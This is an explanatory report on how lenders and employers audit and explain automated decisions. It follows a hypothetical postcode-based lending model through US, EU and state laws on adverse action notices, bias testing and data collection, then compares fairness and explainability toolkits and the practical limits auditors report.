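A US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the notice has to give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

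The official commentary on the regulation doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It gives "length of residence" as an acceptable reason, so the original lender could comply by giving just "postcode". That reason would be true, but it would not reveal the gap in approval rates.

With more inputs, the lender needs some way to pick out the principal reasons. The commentary accepts several methods for scoring systems. In one, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In another, it compares the applicant only with people who reached or barely exceeded the passing score. These can give different answers, as with this invented applicant:

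| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 |
| Average for all applicants | 40 | 25 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 15 |
| Average for applicants who barely passed | 25 | 28 |
| Shortfall | 5 | 18 |

The first method gives income as the main reason, and the second gives savings. The second seems more useful to someone who wants to know what to improve, because it compares them with people who only just qualified for a loan. SHAP scores also depend on the comparison group.

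Even this limited duty is only useful if the reasons are accurate, and Massachusetts alleged that those from the student lender Earnest were not.

### The right to information about the logic

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about how much a company had to disclose. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

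A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the assessment. A dispute over enforcing that ruling reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision.

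The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and giving a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this review as private.

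The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could write, "We refused you because your postcode is not prime, and we would have approved you with a prime postcode." That would probably satisfy the ruling, and it is more helpful than the single word that US law seems to allow. But an applicant who suspected discrimination would still have to get the approval rates some other way.

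The EU right is narrower than the US duty in that it mainly concerns decisions a system makes without meaningful human involvement. A lender can't avoid it just by buying scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* notes that in a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated an automated score as a decision in its own right when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

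### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring all three tools. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The rules distinguish the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, though a lender that builds its own model is both.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent those biases. They also have to look for gaps in the data and make sure the data represent the people the system will assess. The original lender's loan records would be an obvious problem here because they all come from prime postcodes.

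Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The instructions must also include relevant information about the training data and help the deployer interpret the output. These duties require some dataset analysis, group testing and explanation, but the results go to the company using the system, not to the people it assesses.

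Those people have a separate right under Article 86. If a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them, they can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a person made the final decision. The lender would again tell the refused member of B about the postcode. Approval rates for the two groups might appear in the lender's technical records, and a regulator could ask for them, but Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to see them.

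The Act has a different data requirement for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. A reader could find out that a model was trained on text from a particular website, but not how often the text linked women with nursing.

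Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU changed the timetable in 2026 with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published them on 24 July, and they came into force three days later.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR information about the logic | Now |
| Summary of training content, for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 |
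| Articles 10 and 13, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 13, for systems built into products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 explanation | Probably from 2 December 2027 |

The last date is less certain than the others because Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 10 and 13. But Article 86 applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for those systems.

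Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies had to comply. That is reasonable, since "sufficiently representative" data means little to an engineer without some way to measure it. But for the next year, people in the EU will have much the same rights to an explanation as before, without the data and testing duties that would make the explanation more informative.

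The Act also doesn't apply to programs that only carry out rules people wrote by hand. If the lender's staff had thought up the postcode rule themselves, the Act might not cover it.

### Collecting protected data

An auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, but anti-discrimination and privacy laws often restrict that information. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or sex. Home loans are the main exception, because the government wants to monitor who gets them. Other lenders usually have to estimate race from names and addresses, which lets them audit nearly everyone, though the estimates are sometimes wrong. In hiring, employers can invite applicants to state their race and sex, which is more reliable. But many applicants don't answer, and New York's rules forbid auditors to guess the missing answers, so audits there leave many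 people out.

The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not on the list, so they are easier to audit. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data when they needed it to find and correct bias. They had to show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and they had to limit access to the special-category data and delete it afterwards.

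The 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for some of this work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They came into force in July 2026 and the high-risk duties start in December 2027, so some companies may be allowed to test for bias more than a year before they have to. Even with permission, the lender would still need to persuade its applicants to state their group to get the data, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

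The restrictions can prevent open discrimination. The second lender in the earlier comparison needs to know who belongs to B in order to reject half of B's prime-postcode applicants at random. Deleting the group labels would prevent this, but it would also hide the gap that the original lender's postcodes produce. The best arrangement seems to be the one in the ISO/IEC draft on bias, in which an organisation keeps the labels in a separate record for testing.

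### Changes in US law since 2025

US law has long allowed some claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice has unequal effects that the organisation can't justify. Under an executive order issued in April 2025, federal agencies were to use this kind of liability as little as possible. The results include a change to credit law and a proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

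On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on Regulation B, which takes effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists two other changes, on discouraging applicants and on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes concerns adverse action notices, so the lender would still have to give a refused applicant "postcode" as the reason. But the bureau would no longer treat the unequal approval rates as discrimination in themselves. Choosing postcodes in order to exclude group B would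 still be illegal.

Two fair lending groups and two companies sued the bureau over the rule on 27 May. The companies, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders find and reduce bias in their models, so the rule threatens their business as well as contradicting their view of the law. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

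Colorado has moved from preventing discrimination towards explaining decisions. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the Act took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that it applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

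Companies that use automated systems for important decisions will have to notify people beforehand and explain bad outcomes within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). People will also be able to correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it. If the law covered a company like the lender, the change would remove the duty most likely to reveal the gap and keep the duty to explain, which the company could meet by giving "postcode" as the reason.

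California's civil rights rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, don't require a bias audit, but an employer accused of discrimination can cite its tests in its defence, and a worker can cite the lack of them. The quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results also matter, so employers have some reason to act on a bad result, which Local Law 144 doesn't give them. From January 2027, separate privacy rules approved in September 2025 will require many businesses to give people information about the logic of important automated decisions. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, July 2026) described the rules facing employers there as increasingly complex.

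Illinois has gone further on proxies. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 the state has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use. The law specifically forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The lender's rule would clearly be open to challenge under this law if it were used for hiring, but an investigator would need an explanation of the model to discover that it used postcodes.

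### The dispute over outcome tests

The bureau's case against disparate impact in credit rests mainly on the wording of the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau concluded that this phrase doesn't refer to effects (KPMG, 2026). According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the bureau also argues that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate impact claims under every discrimination law. Opponents reply that regulators allowed such claims in lending for decades. They think lenders should answer for neutral policies that disproportionately harm protected groups, even if nobody intended the harm (RISMedia, 2026).

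Another practical objection, stated strongly in the 2025 executive order, is that if unequal results alone put an organisation at legal risk, it may start choosing people by race to even out the numbers. This is plausible, since the lender's easiest way to equalise approval rates is to approve extra members of B because of their group.

How serious the problem is depends on the base rates. In the lending example, 68% of A and 59% of B would repay. A lender that could tell who would repay would approve those shares, with an impact ratio of 0.59 ÷ 0.68 = 0.87, and would pass the four-fifths rule without considering anyone's group. Most of the actual gap comes from using a crude input. But if only 50% of B would repay, the same lender would have a ratio of 0.74 and fail, so an outcome test with a fixed threshold would put pressure on a lender that had made no mistakes.

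Disparate impact law addresses this by treating a gap as only the first step. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York State's recent amendment to its Human Rights Law lets an employer defend a practice that serves a business necessity if no less discriminatory practice would serve that necessity. The perfect lender could pass that test easily. The original lender could show that prime-postcode applicants repay more often, but it would also have to argue that nothing better than postcode was available.

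This kind of test also makes the three tools work together more than most laws that name them do. An audit establishes the gap, an explanation identifies the practice that needs a defence, and data about applicants show whether there is a fairer alternative. The test's main disadvantage is that a lender can't know in advance whether a court will accept its justification, and may spend a lot on testing and lawyers to find out.

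The arguments against holding lenders liable for gaps in approval rates are weaker as arguments against measuring those gaps. A lender can compare approval rates between groups and look for better inputs even if no regulator will punish it for a gap. But it has less reason to pay for this work when the legal risk falls, and the notices it must still send to refused applicants would not reveal what it had failed to measure.

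## How do practitioners combine the tools, and what goes wrong?

The hypothetical lender could investigate its approval gap with existing software, since several packages calculate the measures it needs. Some cover only fairness or only explanation, while others combine both with tools for examining data in one interface. Either kind can give misleading results if the lender loads the wrong records.

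### Separate and combined packages

IBM built separate toolkits for fairness (AI Fairness 360) and explanation (AI Explainability 360). In 2020 it gave both to the Linux Foundation's AI group, which accepted them as separate projects, along with a third toolkit for protecting models from attack (LF AI, 2020).

AI Fairness 360 offers fairness measures for datasets and models, "explanations for these metrics", and algorithms to reduce bias, according to its developers' description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. These explanations cover the measures, so they could help a user interpret an impact ratio of 0.50 but not find out why the lender refused someone. The toolkit overlaps a little with model explanation, since SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes* (2024) list a new bias detector called Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups.

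Two other open-source packages focus on fairness. Fairlearn measures gaps between groups and includes algorithms to reduce them. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, measures bias using research that suggests the four-fifths threshold, according to *Risky Analysis*, a review of AI governance tools (Kaye and Dixon, 2023).

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard combines several packages. Microsoft divides the work into identifying a problem, diagnosing it and mitigating it, and provides components for the first two stages:

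| Stage | What the user can see | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Where the model's errors are concentrated | Error Analysis |
| Identify | Predictions and performance for each group | Fairlearn |
| Diagnose | Which groups have too many or too few records | Part of the dashboard |
| Diagnose | How much each input matters, overall and for one person | InterpretML |
| Diagnose | The smallest changes that would alter a prediction | DiCE |

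Another component estimates effects in the outside world, such as how a medicine changes blood pressure. Users need separate tools, such as Fairlearn, for mitigation.

Microsoft combined the packages because users had to move data and models between tools themselves and could not easily compare the results. In the dashboard, users can define a group of people once and examine it with every component. The lender could select members of B from outside the prime postcodes, then look at their records, the model's errors about them and the inputs behind their refusals.

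The tools share a dataset, so if important records are missing from it, their results may all agree and still be misleading.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify can illustrate this. According to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*, from Amazon's cloud business, it calculates bias measures before and after training, as well as Shapley values. It also draws charts of how predictions change as one input varies. Four of its bias measures would give these results for the lender's postcode model:

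| Measure | Calculation | 900 past loans | 2,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | (records in A − records in B) ÷ all records | 0.33 | 0 |
| Difference in labels | share repaid in A − share repaid in B | 0 | Unknown to the lender |
| Difference in predictions | approval rate in A − approval rate in B | 0 | 0.30 |
| Disparate impact | approval rate in B ÷ approval rate in A | 1 | 0.50 |

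An analyst who loaded only the past loans would get one warning, that A has twice as many records as B. The other three measures would show no difference, because the past loans cover only prime postcodes.

Microsoft's dashboard also supports only models that use data in tables, so it would not work for a lender that pasted applications into a language model. It accepts at most 5,000 records, so users have to cut down larger datasets. If a lender sampled 5,000 of its million applicants at random, a group that made up 3% of applicants would have about 150 people in the sample. The group's measured approval rate could be wrong by 8 percentage points.

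### Maintenance in 2026

Some of these packages have changed little in recent years. According to DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, the latest version of AI Fairness 360 in spring 2026 was still 0.6.1, from April 2024. DepScope also lists July 2024 as the date of the latest release of *raiwidgets*, the open-source version of Microsoft's dashboard.

An unmaintained package could stop working if other software it relies on changes, even though its formulas don't go out of date. The developers of AI Fairness 360 had to edit version 0.6.1 because NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, had removed a feature.

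Microsoft still favours the combined approach in its cloud service. In March 2025 it removed a separate page of model explanations and told users to switch to the dashboard, according to a moderator in Microsoft's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025).

Amazon, by contrast, closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and will add no new features, though existing customers can keep using it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Amazon advises users to calculate the bias measures with general data software and to run the SHAP library directly, as Clarify does internally. It provides sample systems for recording both kinds of result together, but users have to write and check more of the code themselves. Amazon recommends a different evaluation service for language models, but says the service does not replace bias detection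 or explanation for models that use tables.

### An order of work for the lender

Microsoft suggests checking errors and fairness before examining the data. That order would fail for a lender that loaded its loan book, because the lender would find no gap and might never get to the data. It seems safer to check the data first.

To check its data, the lender compares its loans with its applications and finds that it has no repayment outcome for 70% of B's applicants and 40% of A's. It therefore needs the full set of applications to measure approval rates, and new evidence about the people it refused. Suppose it lends to 100 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group, and 50 in each group repay. With samples of that size, the true repayment rates are probably within 10 percentage points of 50%. The true positive rate is then between 0.67 and 0.75 in A and between 0.36 and 0.46 in B,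 so the lender can be fairly confident that good borrowers are less likely to be approved in B.

This test leaves the lender with about 100 defaults. If almost none of the 200 people had repaid, the lender would have little reason to look for more borrowers outside the prime postcodes. If past borrowers from B had appeared to repay less often than those from A, the lender should have checked its labels against payment records before going further.

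The lender compares approval rates in the two groups and finds 60% and 30%, with a similar gap among people who would repay. Both gaps point to a problem in how it selects borrowers. If overall approval rates had differed but people who would repay had been equally likely to be approved in both groups, the next step would have been to examine why repayment rates differed and whether the lender had recorded them correctly.

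The lender looks for the inputs and records behind the gap and finds that postcode accounts for all of it. If group membership had contributed, the lender would need to find out who put it into the decision and whether they had a lawful reason. Since the cause is postcode, the lender should instead look for a better way to predict repayment. Searching the old training records would not help, because they leave out everyone the lender refused.

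Suppose the 200 test loans show that a clean record of paying rent helps predict who will repay. Outside the prime postcodes, half of the applicants in each group have a clean record, and 80% of those with one repay, compared with 20% of those without. The lender changes its rule to approve anyone with either a prime postcode or a clean rent record.

**Measure again.** If the pattern holds for all 2,000 applicants, the results are:

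| | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) | 800 (80%) | 650 (65%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 200 of 680 (29%) | 350 of 590 (59%) | 40 of 680 (6%) | 70 of 590 (12%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The lender makes 550 more loans with the same repayment rate, and the impact ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.81. But a good borrower from B is still twice as likely to be refused as one from A, so the lender has reason to keep looking. It should also test the rule on new applicants, since the rule would probably look better than it is on the 200 loans it was drawn from.

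A new input can also widen the gap in approval rates. If 70% of A's applicants outside the prime postcodes had clean rent records but only 30% of B's did, the same rule would approve 88% of A and 51% of B. The gap would grow from 30 to 37 percentage points, even though the impact ratio would improve to 0.58. The lender would see this risk before changing the rule if it ran a proxy test on the rent records.

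Software can do most of the calculations in these steps, but the lender has to decide to make the test loans and collect the rent records. None of the packages could find an input missing from the data.

### What auditors say they lack

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them. The interviewees worked for 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, charities and newsrooms. The researchers also catalogued 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023.

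The largest category, with 184 tools, helps people set standards, for example through statements of principle or checklists. Another 116 tools analyse performance, including 33 for explanation and 27 for fairness. Only 43 help auditors discover harms, and two help them communicate results.

The researchers found no tools designed for cleaning and managing audit data, although this takes much of an auditor's time. One government auditor said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and whether it makes sense to join them.

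Outside auditors often cannot get a company's data. One auditor said that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. Some journalists preferred to collect a system's outputs themselves, because a company that grants access can control what they see. But the programs they write to gather data from websites often break, and the journalists risk legal action for violating a site's terms.

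SHAP was the most popular performance analysis tool in the catalogue, judging by GitHub activity, but some interviewees doubted the methods behind such tools. One was concerned about input combinations that no real user has. Others wanted to inspect the code, but 42% of explanation tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools.

Users can also misunderstand explanation tools. Kaye and Dixon describe a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately say what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. They also cite a 2020 study of people from 30 organisations, in which Shapley values were the most common way to measure the importance of inputs.

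The interviews by Ojewale and colleagues are limited evidence about the whole profession. The researchers recruited participants mainly through their own contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America. Most of the tools they catalogued were in English and from Western organisations. The study also predates much of the current work on auditing language models.

### How audits become a formality

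One of the auditors described a "culture or communications gap" between legal and compliance staff and engineers. Software can widen this gap if one team runs the analysis and another sees only a summary. Microsoft's dashboard can export its results as a PDF scorecard, which Microsoft suggests attaching to compliance reports. If the lender's engineers made a scorecard from the loan book, its compliance staff would read that approval rates were equal. They wouldn't realise that the figure was useless unless they knew which applicants were missing from the loan book.

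Checklists have a similar weakness. An auditor at a large technology company said that checklists were not the right answer, but that many organisations didn't know where to start without one. A checklist could usefully prompt the lender to compare approval rates, but a tick beside "fairness tested" would not show that the lender had used the wrong records.

Verma and colleagues write that developers often treat documenting their data as optional and too time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once. An auditor may later be unable to tell why the developers left records out.

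Even a good audit may lead to no change. In a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, cited by Ojewale and colleagues, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. More than 65% said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set date. Better software would not solve this, because the organisation can still ignore a correct result.

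Ojewale and colleagues also warn of "audit washing", in which an organisation uses an audit to make an unethical practice look legitimate. For example, an auditor could carefully measure the accuracy of a program that supposedly predicts criminality from a person's appearance without asking whether anyone should use it. They also cite a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits by Wong and colleagues, which found that the toolkits mostly presented ethics as technical work for individual employees. An engineer at the lender might be able to calculate the approval gap but have no authority to pay for test loans.

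### The World Privacy Forum's criticism

Official guidance can spread unsuitable methods further. Kaye and Dixon's review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined 18 guides, software tools and catalogues from governments and international bodies. Seven mentioned, recommended or used SHAP, LIME or a fairness measure based on the four-fifths rule. Kaye and Dixon call such uses "off-label", like prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat.

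| Guidance or tool | What the review counted |
|---|---|
| Chile's terms for buying AI | Says LIME could be used for explanations |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Includes Shapley values in a detailed workbook |
| India's paper on responsible AI | Mentions SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness method | Mentions AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and the four-fifths rule; a related document mentions SHAP and LIME |
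| Singapore's AI Verify | Runs SHAP, and included AI Fairness 360 in its 2022 pilot |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | Gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
| OECD's catalogue of AI tools | Has 15 entries that include the disputed methods |

The 39% therefore measures how widely these methods appear in guidance, not how often anyone misused them. Only the Singapore regulator's document names the four-fifths rule directly. The US framework counts because it mentions AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that includes an algorithm based on research that used the 80% threshold. Many of the toolkit's other measures can be calculated without that threshold. The 15 OECD entries also include Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, which estimate the value of training records rather than explain predictions.

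The criticism is most convincing for the four-fifths rule, a rough guide for US hiring that programmers have turned into a fixed threshold for any decision in any country. The lender's revised rule would pass that threshold with a ratio of 0.81, but it still refuses good borrowers from B twice as often as those from A.

"Off-label" describes SHAP and LIME less accurately. Shapley's formula came from game theory, as Kaye and Dixon point out, but researchers designed both methods to explain machine learning models. The stronger objections concern reliability. LIME uses random samples, so two explanations of the same decision can differ, and SHAP scores depend on which inputs the analyst includes. These are good reasons to repeat the analysis and report the settings, but they don't show that guidance should never mention the methods. The Singapore regulator's document on SHAP and LIME warns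 that explanation methods may introduce bias, yet the review counts it alongside guidance with no such warning.

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, replied that the OECD knew about the concerns and agreed with them. According to Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Perset said the OECD could not check every tool, did not endorse those in its catalogue, and was working on a way for people to report problems. That seems a reasonable start, but a government department choosing software may still take a listing as a recommendation. Some of the criticism came from Dixon, who helped to create the catalogue.

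Dixon told VentureBeat that there were no established requirements for checking the quality of such tools. She and Kaye recommend that publishers label each tool with its test results, its funders, and when people should and should not use it. A label on the four-fifths calculation could warn the lender that the threshold was meant for hiring.
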